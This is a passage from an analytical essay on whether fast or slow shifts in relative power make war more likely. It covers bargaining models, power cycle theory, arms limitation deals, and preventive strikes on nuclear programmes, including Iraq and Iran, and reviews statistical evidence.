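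Kugler and Tammen suggest another reason the risk could fall. In their model, conflict depends on satisfaction with the existing order as well as on relative power, so one satisfied state can overtake another peacefully, and the two can become more closely integrated afterwards. They wanted the United States to use its remaining lead to draw China into economic and security arrangements, starting with China's entry into the World Trade Organization. They estimated that American preponderance in Asia would last about 25 years, which they thought was "not a long time" for changing international structures and perceptions. On this view, a slower transition gives the two states more time to remove the grievance that would make parity dangerous. But a grievance left unaddressed for twenty years could just as well get worse.

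### When a long decline makes war unavoidable

A slow shift can also lead to war without any spark or misjudgment, even if it never meets Powell's one-step condition. In *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, Colin Krainin analysed a model in which power shifts over any number of periods and both sides know everything relevant. He found that slow but persistent shifts can cause preventive war, and that war may come only after a delay. He presented this as linking the long-term shifts of power transition theory to the commitment problem in bargaining models.

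Extending Powell's condition to a shift that takes *k* years shows why. As before, *p* is the rising state's chance of winning now, *d* the share of benefits that war destroys and δ the weight a state places on next year's benefits. Let *p*ₖ be the rising state's chance of winning after *k* years. In each year of the shift, the most the rising state can hand over is everything. From year *k* on, it will not accept less than it could win by fighting. If the declining state would rather fight now than take even these generous terms, no peaceful path through the whole shift exists. This happens when

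$$(1-d)\,[(1-p)+\delta^{k}p_k]>1$$

The only changes from the one-step condition are that δ becomes δ to the power *k* and that next year's chance of winning becomes the chance after *k* years.

In the example, war destroys a fifth of the benefits, δ is 0.95, and the declining state's chance of winning falls from 0.8 to 0.3. If the fall takes 8 years, the left side is about 1.01, and war is unavoidable. If it takes 9 years, the left side is about 0.99, and the condition no longer rules out a deal. So a fall of 0.1 a year for five years leads to war, although no single year's fall is large enough to cause war on its own.

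The length of the shift enters the condition only through δ, so what counts as slow depends on how patient the states are:

| Weight on next year's benefits (δ) | Longest shift for which war is unavoidable |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 4 years |
| 0.95 | 8 years |
| 0.98 | 21 years |
| 0.99 | 43 years |

For perfectly patient states, speed would not matter. A fall in relative power from 0.8 to 0.3 over a century would be as bad as the same fall over a few days, provided both sides saw it coming. Speed matters to real states because leaders care less about the distant future. A long shift also gives the rising state many years to compensate its rival.

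The condition assumes that the rising state could give its rival all the benefits for eight years, but it is hard to imagine a government doing that. If the rising state could never let its rival have more than 80 percent of the benefits, war would be unavoidable for shifts of up to 15 years.

Long-term economic growth still does not easily meet the condition. The challenger that gains 5 percent a year, for example, spends about nine years near parity, during which its chance of winning rises from 0.44 to 0.56. If states were perfectly patient, this whole shift would make war unavoidable if fighting destroyed less than 10 percent of the benefits, compared with about 1 percent when each year is considered separately. But the 10 percent limit drops to about 2 percent if δ is 0.98, and if δ is 0.95, even a war that destroyed nothing would be avoidable. The multi-year argument therefore makes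 slow economic shifts considerably more dangerous than Powell's one-step version does, but only for governments that look very far ahead.

It also cannot show that slow shifts are worse than fast ones. If war is unavoidable when a known shift takes eight years, it is also unavoidable when the same shift takes four. Only the exposure argument implies that a slower shift is more dangerous.

### Why the war may come late

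War is delayed in Krainin's result because each year of peace saves a year of war damage, and the two states can share the savings. A declining state that will eventually have to fight has better odds if it fights now, but it will wait a year if the rising state concedes enough to make up for the fall in those odds.

In the example with benefits of 100 a year, the rising state can give the declining state at most 36 more this year than a war would. The declining state loses 0.8 in every later year for each percentage point its chance of winning falls, and that loss is worth about 15 today if δ is 0.95. So it will wait only if its chance falls by less than about 2.4 points that year. An even fall from 0.8 to 0.3 over eight years is more than 6 points a year, so the declining state attacks at the start.

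Now suppose the declining state's chance of winning falls slowly at first, from 0.80 to 0.76 over four years, and then drops to 0.30 over the next four. In each of the first four years, both states prefer peace to war if the declining state receives between 80 and 96 of the 100. After that, its chance falls too quickly for any share of the 100 to make up for the loss, and it attacks.

In this imaginary war, both governments know the whole path of the power shift from the beginning. After four calm years of generous concessions, the declining state attacks just as its rival's rise speeds up. A historian could easily make the mistake of thinking that the acceleration took the declining state by surprise.

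### Turning points and inflection points

Doran's theory also places the danger at points where the rate of change shifts, but he argues that leaders do not see these shifts coming. In *Confronting the Principles of the Power Cycle*, he explains the S-shaped curves that he and Parsons fitted to the great powers. His theory concerns a state's share of all the power in the international system, which rises whenever the state grows faster than the system as a whole. But shares cannot add up to more than 100 percent, so even if every state's growth rate stays constant, a rising state's yearly gains get larger for a while and then smaller. A state that already holds much of the total needs ever more output to keep gaining at the same pace.

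For example, suppose a state with a tenth of the world's output grows at 6 percent a year while everyone else grows at 2 percent. At first its share rises by about a third of a percentage point a year. After 57 years it has half of world output and gains almost one point a year. When its share reaches 80 percent, the yearly gain is down to about 0.6 points, although neither growth rate has changed.

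Doran calls the turning and inflection points of these curves critical points. Apart from the shock to leaders' expectations, he stresses that a state's foreign policy role, meaning the position and influence that other governments allow it to exercise, tends to lag behind its power. A rising state has a smaller role than its power would support, because others are slow to make room or because it prefers to postpone the responsibility. A declining state has a larger role than its power supports, because its allies do not want it to step back and its own elites are used to the benefits. Governments can ignore these gaps for decades, until a critical point exposes them.

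Doran's example is the Crimean War. By his dating, Russia was passing through the inflection point in its decline in 1852, and Austria had passed its peak within the previous decade. France then pressed claims in the Ottoman Empire as protector of the Latin Christians, which threatened Russia's traditional role as protector of the Balkan Slavs. When the Sultan refused Russia equal recognition, Russia occupied Moldavia and Wallachia, and war followed. Doran thinks the challenge to Russia's role and the shock of relative decline together caused the war. The example is imperfect because Austria was also near a critical point but stayed out of the fighting.

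One objection is that governments cannot know where they are on such a curve. Doran replies that leaders follow long-term momentum more than yearly fluctuations, so false alarms are unlikely to mislead them. He also thinks the difficulty of prediction supports his case. Leaders cannot forecast their countries' turning points, just as economists cannot forecast those of business cycles, so leaders cannot prepare and the discovery comes as a shock.

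This reply works better for a peak than for an inflection point. Doran acknowledges that the size of the yearly gain hardly changes at an inflection point, which makes it nearly invisible at the time. In the example of the state growing at 6 percent, a leader who extended the trend in a straight line from the inflection point would expect a share of 69 percent twenty years later, when the true share would be 68 percent. A one-point error seems unlikely to traumatise a government. At a peak, a straight-line forecast would eventually be wrong about even the direction of change.

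If the shock to expectations caused the wars, inflection points should be less dangerous than turning points, but Doran and Parsons found the reverse. The cause may instead be the high speed of the shift at an inflection point, or the fitted curves may put the critical points in the wrong years. Doran's chart of shares of power from 1500 to 1993 relies on estimates before 1815, so its first three centuries are little help in deciding between these explanations.

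Studies of dyad-years are not well suited to testing Doran's claim either. Fogg, for example, measured speed as the average yearly change over five years, which does not distinguish a steady shift from a sudden jump within that period. He argued that sudden jumps make leaders more crisis-minded, and that by averaging them out he probably understated the effect of speed.

### Rising powers that slow down

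In *The Peril of Peaking Powers* (*International Security*, 2023), Beckley argues that a fast-rising power may become more aggressive when its economic growth slows. By then it has ambitions and the means to pursue them, and it begins to fear that its best chance is passing. He and Hal Brands applied the idea to China in their book *Danger Zone*. According to The Maritime Executive's 2023 review of the book, the common view is nearly the reverse, that the threat comes from a surging China about to overtake an exhausted United States.

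A slowdown need not mean decline, however. A challenger whose growth falls from 8 percent to 4 is still catching up with a dominant state that grows at 2 percent. It just does so at a third of the earlier pace. Suppose the challenger has reached 90 percent of the dominant state's power when its growth changes:

| Growth gap from now on | Which state expects to be weaker later? | Years left between 80 and 120 percent |
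|---|---|---|
| 6 points (no slowdown) | Dominant state | 5 |
| 2 points | Dominant state | 15 |
| None | Neither | No end |
| Minus 2 points | Challenger | 6 |

The challenger has a closing window only in the last row. In the two middle rows, a slowdown gives the dominant state more time or removes its reason to fear the future, so its preventive motive for war weakens and the challenger does not gain one. This would fit the view of Defense Priorities, an American think tank, that the danger of the kind of war attributed to Thucydides, between a rising power and an established one, "may just have passed" for China and the United States. Under the exposure argument, however, the slowdown in these rows is dangerous because it keeps the two states near parity. At a yearly risk of 2 percent, the total risk over thirty years of stalemate would be about 45 percent.

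Even in the last row, the motive for war is fairly weak on the bargaining account. If the challenger falls from 90 to 80 percent of the dominant state's power, its chance of winning drops from about 0.47 to 0.44. This makes war unavoidable only if war destroys less than 3 percent of the benefits, even when both states are perfectly patient. So if slowing powers do tend to become more aggressive, they probably do so for other reasons, such as frustrated ambitions, trouble at home or leaders who expect a much steeper fall than is likely. The two sides may also interpret a slowdown differently. If the challenger's leaders see it as the start of a decline while the dominant state sees it as a pause, each government expects its relative position to worsen.

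All of these arguments about slow shifts assume that differences in economic growth usually bring about transitions. Lebow and Valentino (2009) dispute this in *Lost in transition*. They find that power transitions are very rare, seldom result from different rates of economic growth, and have mostly been peaceful. In their view, transitions more often result from wars than cause them. A defeated country can lose most of its relative power in a few years, so some of the fastest shifts on record may be fast because they followed a war.

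## Can a fast shift pass without war?

In Powell's model, the timing of the power shift is fixed in advance, and the two states can only fight or bargain over the benefits. Real governments can also choose whether to build the fleet or reactor that frightens a rival, and they can offer to stop building it. They usually know less about the future balance of power than the states in the model do.

### Threatening to attack a weapons programme

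A power shift is exogenous if it happens to states, as when one economy outgrows another, and endogenous if a state chooses it, as when it builds a new weapon. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that shifts large and fast enough to create a serious danger of war are almost always endogenous. Kocher's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* illustrates this with the 1980s, when the Japanese and German economies were gaining quickly on the American one. Neither country built a powerful military or nuclear weapons, and the United States never saw their growth as a security threat. Iran was if anything losing ground economically when Kocher wrote, but a nuclear weapon would have made it safe from an American invasion for the first time.

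A weapons programme takes years to produce usable weapons. If a stronger state can see the programme, it can attack before the weapons are ready, and a rival that expects this has no reason to start building. The threat to attack is credible when the coming shift is large enough to make fighting better than any deal, the same condition that makes war unavoidable in Powell's model. Debs and Monteiro conclude that the commitment problem never causes war by itself when power comes from visible military investments, because states attempt only shifts that are too small to fight over.

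War then requires uncertainty about what the other side is building. Suppose the stronger state loses 20 by attacking and 50 by letting its rival finish a weapon. If it cannot see what the rival is doing, it does better by attacking whenever it thinks the chance of a secret programme is above 40 percent. So it may attack a rival it thinks is probably innocent. If it would lose 200 from the finished weapon, any chance above 10 percent is enough.

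If the stronger state never attacked on suspicion, its rival could safely arm in secret. But if the rival always armed, the stronger state would always attack, and arming would be pointless. The likely result is that rivals sometimes arm, stronger states sometimes attack, and some attacks hit states with no weapons programme.

The argument doesn't cover fast shifts that nobody in the weaker state decided on, such as the collapse of its enemy's alliance, or the long, slow declines that Krainin studied, since a government can hardly deter its rival's economy from growing. A programme's purpose has to be visible as well as its existence. Iraq's Osiraq reactor was a civilian facility that France supplied and international inspectors monitored. Israel knew where it was, but bombed it in 1981 because it did not believe the stated purpose.

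Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, are less confident that visibility helps. In their model, one state works on a bomb while another gets imperfect information about its progress. The observer waits until the bomb seems imminent before attacking, and whether it notices in time depends on chance. The outcomes include states getting the bomb undetected, crises over suspected progress and mistaken wars. Bas and Coe also find that better monitoring may encourage states to start programmes. A plausible reason is that an observer who trusts its intelligence can wait, which makes the early years of a programme safer.

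The two models differ on how early the observer is willing to strike. Debs and Monteiro say that starting a programme would waste money if the observer would certainly attack before the last step. In Bas and Coe's model, the observer may not notice the last step, and that chance can make a programme worth starting.

### Bargaining over the sources of power

A rising state that fears an attack could also offer to stay weaker. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) asks why the literature on commitment problems paid so little attention to this option. Chadefaux starts from a standard two-period model, in which patient states go to war if the rising state's chance of winning would more than double from one period to the next. He then lets the states bargain over military resources as well as territory, and each side's share of the resources determines its chance of winning in the next period.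 War never occurs in this version, however large or fast the shift would have been.

The rising state does not have to give up its whole rise to avoid war. In the earlier example, its chance of winning goes from 0.2 to 0.7 in a year. If it gave up enough arms to keep that chance from rising above 0.47 (with δ at 0.95), the declining state would no longer have to attack. It would have to give up at least that much even if it also handed over all of the first year's benefits, and more if it kept some of them.

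Chadefaux gives historical examples of such bargains. In the 1760s the French minister Choiseul kept the French navy at two-thirds the size of the British navy to avoid provoking a preventive attack. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty limited the fleets of five powers when the United States was on course to overtake Britain at sea, and involved scrapping 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. In 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the removal of missiles from Cuba that would have greatly strengthened the Soviet position once they were ready to fire. States have also bargained over the underlying sources of power, such as territory. When Russian victories over Turkey alarmed Austria, Russia and Austria kept the peace between them by taking land from Poland.

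These cases show that states bargain over power, but not that they would otherwise have fought. Britain and the United States might well have stayed at peace without a naval treaty, although Chadefaux quotes officials of the time who took the danger seriously. He thinks the known cases understate how common such restraint is, because a state that quietly decides not to build something leaves little trace. He is probably right, but the lack of evidence makes his argument hard to test.

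He argues that a bargain can fail when a capability cannot be divided into small enough pieces. His example is a first nuclear weapon. The rising state may be able to offer only a concession too small to reassure its rival, or one so large that it leaves itself at the rival's mercy. Libya made the second kind of concession when it gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, and eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its government.

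Other sources of power are things people also want for their own sake. A state can scrap warships without making its citizens poorer, but China is unlikely to slow its economy to reassure its neighbours. Chadefaux finds that when the same goods bring both wealth and power, war can occur if the rising state cares less about the future than the declining one. The declining state then demands a lot now to protect its future position, and its less patient rival refuses. Assuming that autocrats are more patient, he suggests that a declining autocracy facing a rising democracy would be the most dangerous pair, but he admits that a government's patience is hard to observe.

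Third countries also make reassurance harder. A state that disarms to reassure one neighbour becomes weaker against all the others, and the more it gives up, the weaker it becomes. Domestic politics can also be an obstacle. A would-be assassin shot the Japanese prime minister Hamaguchi in 1930, after his government signed a follow-up to the Washington treaty that nationalists saw as a betrayal. A new government may also abandon the old one's promises. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and it was soon building warships without treaty limits.

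Japan's exit points to a weakness in the model. Because the model has only two periods, a state that gives up its weapons has no time to rebuild them. Real states usually can rebuild, so how much a concession reassures a rival depends on how long it would take to reverse. Replacing a sunk battleship takes several years, while restarting a machine that enriches uranium may take only weeks.

### Not knowing how far power will shift

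In Bas and Schub (2017), *Peaceful Uncertainty*, states must estimate next year's balance of power from their own and their rivals' past and present capabilities. Bas and Schub find that the commitment problem still causes wars in this setting, but fewer than the older models predict.

Suppose a state's chance of winning has just jumped from 0.5 to 0.8. If it knew the advantage would be gone next year, it would expect a fall of 0.3. With a fifth of the benefits at stake and patient states, that is above Powell's threshold of 0.25, so it would attack while it could. But if it is unsure whether the advantage will last and gives equal weight to the old balance and the new one, it expects a chance of 0.65 next year. That is a fall of only 0.15, so a deal can hold. Bas and Schub conclude that a sudden window of opportunity is less dangerous than earlier theories suggest, and they report support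 for this in tests on power shifts and wars between states.

Uncertainty helps prevent war here only because it makes the expected shift smaller. If a state thought its chance of winning was equally likely to fall by 0.3 or 0.7, it would still expect a fall of 0.5 and would still attack, unless it disliked the gamble of war itself. Uncertainty could even make war more likely, by leading a state to fear a shift that is not coming.

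Bas and Schub find that uncertainty promotes peace, while Debs and Monteiro find that war requires it, because the two papers make different comparisons. Bas and Schub compare uncertain states with states that know a shift is coming and cannot stop it. Debs and Monteiro compare uncertain states with states that can see a weapons programme and deter it. The right comparison depends on whether the shift is a choice. Developing a new weapon usually is, so secrecy seems more likely to cause a war than to prevent one.

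A fast shift can sometimes pass without war. Dong's dissertation, *Essays on Power Shifts, Information Uncertainty and International Conflict*, examines rising states that stall negotiations while they grow stronger. The other side cannot always tell deliberate stalling from ordinary delay, and it does not want to fight a destructive war over the latter, so the shift may be complete before it decides how to respond. Stalling probably works better for a shift that takes months than for one that takes years, because a long delay looks deliberate.

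### What nuclear retaliation changes

Under Powell's condition, no shift is large enough to make war unavoidable if *d*, the share of the benefits that war destroys, is at least a half. A nuclear exchange would destroy far more than half of what most governments care about, so the speed of a shift in conventional power should matter much less between two states that can each retaliate with nuclear weapons.

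But some shifts change how destructive a war would be. Let *d*₁ be the share that war would destroy now and *d*₂ the share it would destroy after the shift, and let *p* and *p*₂ be the rising state's chances of winning at those two times. For patient states, Powell's condition then becomes

$$(1-p)(1-d_1)+p_2(1-d_2)>1$$

The table applies this to benefits of 100 a year, assuming that a conventional war destroys 20 of them and a nuclear war 80. In the last row, the rising state gains the ability to destroy its rival's nuclear forces in a single strike, after which it could win a war with a loss of 5. The last column gives the range from the worst to the best peace terms the declining state might get after the shift.

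| Who can retaliate with nuclear weapons | Declining state's chance of winning | What fighting now is worth to it | What peace after the shift is worth to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither state | 0.8, then 0.3 | 64 | 24 to 44 |
| Both states, before and after | 0.8, then 0.3 | 16 | 6 to 86 |
| Rising state gains the ability | 0.8, then 0.3 | 64 | 6 to 86 |
| Declining state loses the ability | 0.5, then 0 | 10 | 0 to 5 |

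When both states can retaliate throughout, the declining state has little reason to fight unless it expects very harsh terms. When it is about to lose its own ability to retaliate, it must fight, even though the war would be ruinous, because the peace that follows would be worse. (In practice it would presumably try to hide its weapons or build more of them first.)

The third row describes most disputes over new nuclear programmes. War would do little damage today but would be ruinous once the rival has a bomb. War is still avoidable, since the rival will not want a nuclear war either. But peace is as good as attacking now only if the declining state keeps nearly three quarters of what the two sides gain by not fighting. If they split the gain evenly, it gets 46 from peace, compared with 64 from attacking now. So a first bomb is dangerous mainly if the other side expects its owner to drive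 a hard bargain.

The danger of war should largely pass once a state has nuclear weapons. In the appendix to their article, Bas and Coe prove that no war occurs in their model after the state acquires them. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz similarly claimed that preventive strikes on states that have or may have nuclear weapons are "hard to imagine". Fuhrmann quotes this claim in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* and then lists governments that had considered such strikes. Some American officials called for strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and the Soviet Union seriously considered attacking Chinese nuclear facilities in 1969. Neither attack took place, so Waltz's claim is more accurate about what states do than about what they consider.

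Nuclear weapons do not rule out every war, though. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (2025) points out that no state would deliberately start a nuclear exchange with a rival that can strike back unless its survival were at stake, so nuclear states can still fight conventional wars over lesser things. In such a limited war, *d* could be well below a half, and the old threshold would apply again.

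### Nuclear programmes attacked and spared

Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected every known case since 1941 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They counted serious consideration only where there was evidence of it at the top, such as a leader authorising a strike, asking another country to help with one, or arguing for one in private. Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen occasions on which states targeted the facilities of countries without nuclear weapons. The main cases in his survey are these:

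| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Attacked during a war | German-run heavy water plant in Norway (Allies, 1942–44); Iraq (Iran, 1980); Iran (Iraq, from 1984); Iraq (United States, 1991) |
| Attacked outside a full-scale war | Iraq (Israel, 1981); Syria (Israel, 2007); Iraq (United States, 1993, and with Britain, 1998) |
| Considered but spared | China (United States, early 1960s); Israel (Egypt, 1967); South Africa (Soviet Union, 1970s); Pakistan (India, 1982 to 1987); India (Pakistan, 1984); North Korea (South Korea, 1991, and United States, 1994) |

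In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (January 2012), Fuhrmann and Kreps counted only two peacetime strikes in seventy years, Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria. They presumably treated the American strikes of the 1990s as a continuation of the Gulf War. Neither raid led to a war. The 1981 attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, and after the 2007 attack Syria bulldozed the site and said little. A limited strike on a single building is much less destructive than the war in Powell's model, so a state can stop a sudden shift without fighting over everything at stake. But India's leaders approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant and called it off at the last minute, and Fuhrmann thinks it could well have led to war.

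The most striking case of restraint is the American response to China's nuclear program in the 1960s. President Kennedy seriously considered using force to stop it, and the options included tactical nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs. The United States held back, China tested a bomb in 1964, and the two countries did not go to war afterward.

In a statistical analysis of the years from 1941 to 2000, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) found that states attack nuclear programmes when a particular country's bomb would seem highly threatening to them. An attack is more likely if the two states have a history of violent conflict or if the country with the programme has an authoritarian government. Every state attacked was authoritarian, although four democracies, Britain, France, India and Australia, also built the bomb or considered it. Israel never struck Algeria, which may have wanted nuclear weapons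 but had not fought a major war against Israel.

The shift is about equally fast in all of these cases, since a British bomb and an Iraqi bomb would each have appeared on a single day. If attacks depend so heavily on who is getting the bomb, a large, fast shift is at most one of the things needed for a war.

An early draft of the study, *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2009), also found little sign that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deters attackers. This doesn't fit well with Fuhrmann's own case histories, which report that the United States held back from attacking China and North Korea partly because it expected the military consequences to be too severe, and that India worried about condemnation. The statistics may miss such effects because leaders' fears are hard to measure.

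In *Unfair Fights*, Schub (2017) used rivals' nuclear programmes to test how the balance of power before a shift affects the risk of conflict. He found that conflict is most likely when a dominant state faces a weak state on the rise. Looming transitions in which the rising state approaches and passes parity were not especially dangerous. An early poster version of the study covers 113 cases of rivals with nuclear programmes. For a pair close to parity, such as Egypt and Iraq after 1976, the estimated chance of preventive conflict was 16 percent. For a pair as unequal as the United States and Iraq after 1987, it was about 21 points higher, which still made conflict less likely than not.

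Schub explains the pattern by adding to Fearon's model that war against a weak state has lower costs and that risk-averse leaders prefer a war they are nearly sure to win. But the cost of war hardly matters in that model when states are patient, so these effects would be very small. A simpler explanation is that strong states are the ones able to carry out a strike. Fuhrmann's example is Zambia, which may have feared a South African bomb in the 1970s but could not have done much about it.

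The number of targets also matters. Iraq's nuclear programme in 1981 and Syria's in 2007 each depended on a single facility. Once a programme is spread over many sites, some of them secret, bombing may no longer stop it. The declining state can therefore lose its chance to strike effectively well before the bomb is ready, which puts it under pressure to act while the evidence is still thin.

States have other ways to slow a programme. Horschig (2024), in the replication data for *Turning a Blind Eye*, lists preventive attacks from 1942 to 2023 and finds that they became more frequent overall. Assassinations were the most common method, ahead of airstrikes and sabotage. Killing scientists targets their knowledge, which, on Chadefaux's account, a state can hardly hand over in a bargain. But Inkstick's *The Long History of Assassinating Nuclear Scientists* reports research suggesting that these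 killings rarely destroy a programme and may make the country want the bomb more.

### Iraq in 2003

Debs and Monteiro use the American invasion of Iraq as their main case. The Bush administration wrongly believed that Saddam Hussein had a nuclear weapons programme. Debs and Monteiro argue that an Iraqi bomb would have shifted power so much that even a fairly uncertain suspicion was enough to lead to war.

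The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for weapons after the invasion, concluded that Saddam wanted to keep some ambiguity about Iraq's weapons, rather than simply prove its innocence, because he was afraid of looking weak to Iran. This is Chadefaux's problem of third countries. Openness would have reassured Washington but exposed Iraq to a neighbour it had fought for eight years.

The political scientist David Lake objected that there was practically no uncertainty, since nearly everyone in the administration was convinced that Iraq was developing such weapons. There is some support for his objection. Less than two weeks before the invasion, the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors had returned to Iraq, told the UN Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, and the invasion still went ahead. If the administration had been weighing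 probabilities, that report should have had some influence on its decision.

The inspectors' clean report may have counted for little because inspectors had missed much of Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 war, as had the American planners who drew up the target lists. A government that remembered this could reasonably discount the report. But several senior officials had also called for Saddam's removal since the late 1990s, which suggests that fear of a power shift was not their only motive. The case supports Debs and Monteiro's claim that preventive wars can hit states with no programme, but it is weaker evidence that better information would have prevented the 2003 war.

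### Iran in 2025 and 2026

In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than the news coverage implied. Iran and Israel had never fought each other directly, Iran had spread its facilities over many sites and might have secret ones, and it had the scientists to rebuild quickly.

For a time, Iran and its rivals bargained over power itself. Under a 2015 agreement with the United States and other powers, Iran limited how much uranium it enriched and to what level, in exchange for sanctions relief. This avoided the problem that a first bomb is indivisible, because a stock of enriched uranium can be made larger or smaller. The agreement failed in another way that Chadefaux describes, through a change of leadership. President Trump withdrew the United States in 2018, and Iran later began enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to weapons grade.

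Iran and Israel exchanged direct missile and air strikes in 2024, so by 2025 they had the history of violent conflict they lacked in 2012. Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, and the United States joined by bombing three nuclear sites. The BESA Center's *Israel's Attacks on Nuclear Facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran* (2025) treats the campaign as the third in a series that began with Osiraq. Unlike the earlier two attacks, it led to twelve days of fighting.

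Prime Minister Netanyahu said Iran had taken steps to turn its enriched uranium into weapons and might have a bomb within months. Iran said, as it always had, that its programme was peaceful. The American director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, and Trump said in June that she was wrong. The head of the International Atomic Energy Agency said his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb.

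The attackers could see much of the programme, including how much uranium Iran had enriched, but disagreed even with their own experts about what it was for. That fits Bas and Coe's model fairly well, since the attack came when one government judged that Iran was close to a bomb. It fits poorly with the idea that the threat of attack is enough to stop a programme that others can see. Iran knew that Israel might attack, had seen it do so twice elsewhere, and kept enriching uranium in view of inspectors.

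The damage was also disputed. Trump said the strikes had obliterated the sites, an early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear program at a few months, and the Pentagon later estimated it at up to two years. Iran then restricted the inspectors' access, and they could no longer account for its most highly enriched uranium.

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again, on a much larger scale than in June 2025. Closeness to a bomb does not easily explain the timing, because the June strikes had presumably left Iran further from one. Two other explanations fit the arguments above. The attackers knew less about the programme than before, which in Debs and Monteiro's account makes an attack based on suspicion more likely. Iran was also unusually weak, having lost much of its air defence, and its enemies may have wanted to act before it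 recovered. They may also have had aims that had little to do with the nuclear programme.

In the bargaining models, a state that wins a war never has to worry about the shift again. A strike on a nuclear programme only postpones the shift, because the country keeps its scientists and any material it hid. Its rivals may have to decide again within a year or two whether to attack, probably with worse information.

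## What do the statistical tests find?

If fast power shifts make war more likely, pairs of states whose relative power was changing quickly should have fought more often than other pairs. Political scientists have looked for this pattern since at least the early 1990s, and their results range from no effect to a fairly large one. Much of the disagreement comes from how they measured speed, and a few tests that seem to measure speed actually measure something else.

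### Growth rates and the willingness to fight

In the best-known negative result, Kim and Morrow found that the rising state's growth rate did not affect the chance of war. They tested pairs of great powers and counted allies' support as part of each side's capabilities. Their model of why states fight during a power shift also gives some reason to expect this result.

In the model, a rising state overtakes a declining one over a fixed period. Either state may be risk-averse, preferring what it has to an even gamble between gaining and losing the same amount, or risk-acceptant, preferring the gamble. At any moment the rising state can demand a change in the status quo, and the declining state can resist or give in. If it resists, there is a war, and the balance of power at that moment determines what each side can expect for the rest of the period. If it gives in, it will give in to every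 later demand too, because it only gets weaker. From then on the rising state gets without a fight whatever it could have expected to win in a war.

So the declining state has to choose between paying for a war now, which fixes the terms at today's odds, and accepting terms that keep getting worse. Early in the period many bad years lie ahead, and the war is worth its cost. Near the end there are few left, and it is not. Somewhere in between, the declining state stops resisting. *War and Power*, a lecture from a mathematics course at Florida State University, gives a formula for this moment. Let time run from −1 to 1, with the two states equal in power at 0. A declining state that is neutral about risk resists until

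$$t_c = 1-\sqrt{\frac{12\,C}{\gamma}}$$

where *C* is the cost of war and γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the rising state's growth rate relative to the declining state's. A larger γ makes this moment later. A state that is declining quickly loses more by giving in, so it resists for longer.

Faster growth gives the rising state a reason to wait, since it will soon be much stronger. In the appendix to their article, Kim and Morrow worked out when the rising state would rather fight than wait. Across the values they considered typical, it was more willing to fight if it grew slowly, disliked the status quo, accepted risks and expected war to do it little harm. But this calculation held the declining state's stopping point constant. Faster growth also moves that point later, so the rising state has to wait longer for its concessions, which gives it a little more reason to fight for them.

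The formulas in *War and Power* make it possible to put these effects together. Suppose that both states are neutral about risk, that the rising state holds 20 percent of a disputed territory, and that war costs each side 1.5 percent of what the whole territory is worth to it over the period. Three growth rates then give these results:

| Share the rising state can expect from war, at the start and end of the period | Declining state resists until | Rising state's largest gain from fighting instead of waiting | Both would fight until |
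|---|---|---|---|
| 45 percent, then 55 | 45 percent of the way through | 5.8 percent of the territory's value | 32 percent of the way through |
| 40 percent, then 60 | 61 percent | 4.5 percent | 47 percent |
| 35 percent, then 65 | 68 percent | 2.6 percent | 55 percent |

As growth gets faster, the rising state gains less from fighting, but the share of the period in which both sides would fight increases from about a third to more than half. Which effect matters more depends on factors outside the model, such as how often disputes arise and how good a reason a state needs to start a war. Finding no statistical effect is therefore about what one would expect if the model is right.

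The table also shows that the model cannot separate the speed of a power shift from its size. Because the period always has the same length, a state that grows faster also rises further, so the growth rate measures both.

The model's predictions about risk attitudes are less robust than those about growth. According to the lecture, a declining state's appetite for risk can make it resist for longer or for less time, depending on which of two reasonable formulas represents its preferences. Growth has the same effect on the declining state under both formulas.

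A null result from a small group of states is also weak evidence that speed doesn't matter. Suppose a researcher has 100 cases of great-power pairs, half of them with a fast-growing challenger, and a fast rise doubles the chance of war from 10 to 20 percent. An ordinary significance test would detect the difference only about three times in ten. So Kim and Morrow's finding is evidence against a very large effect of growth rates, but it is not a strong reason to give up the belief that speed doubles the danger.

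Kim and Morrow also argued against Organski's view that a latecomer's resentment builds as it grows. They reasoned that if everyone can see a state rising, others should grant its demands bit by bit, and its grievances should never build up enough to cause a major war. This argument is weaker if concessions take years to arrange and power shifts faster than that, in which case speed might matter for a reason their model leaves out.

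### Rivals, arms and the preventive motive

Other researchers looked for the effect in states that already had a reason to fight. Frank Wayman (1996) found that war between rivals was more likely when the weaker one was rapidly approaching the stronger in power. Studying only rivals leaves out the many pairs with no quarrel, but rivals differ from other pairs in many ways, and a state losing a rivalry is likely to build up its forces because it already expects to fight.

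Douglas Lemke and Suzanne Werner (1996) treated an unusually fast military buildup as a sign of what a state wants. In Fogg's account of the idea, a quick buildup by the weaker state signals a commitment to changing the status quo, while one by the stronger state signals a commitment to keeping it. Lemke and Werner found that war was more likely when a pair was near parity and the challenger was arming unusually fast, both among the great powers and among neighbours in South America. This finding is consistent with the claim that fast shifts are dangerous, but equally consistent with the claim that dissatisfied states arm and then fight, whatever the speed of the power shift. Fogg noted that his own measure of speed also partly reflects military buildups, because two of the six components of CINC are military.

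These studies leave out the preventive motive, on which the bargaining account rests. In *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War*, Lemke (2003) remarked that no one had yet tested in general how common the motive is or how much it matters. He defined it so that he could identify it in data, and found that it was often present when wars broke out but had no consistent statistical effect on the probability of war. This makes sense because power is nearly always shifting between some pair of states. In most wars someone can say that a rival was gaining, but the same is true of the far larger number of years in which nobody fought.

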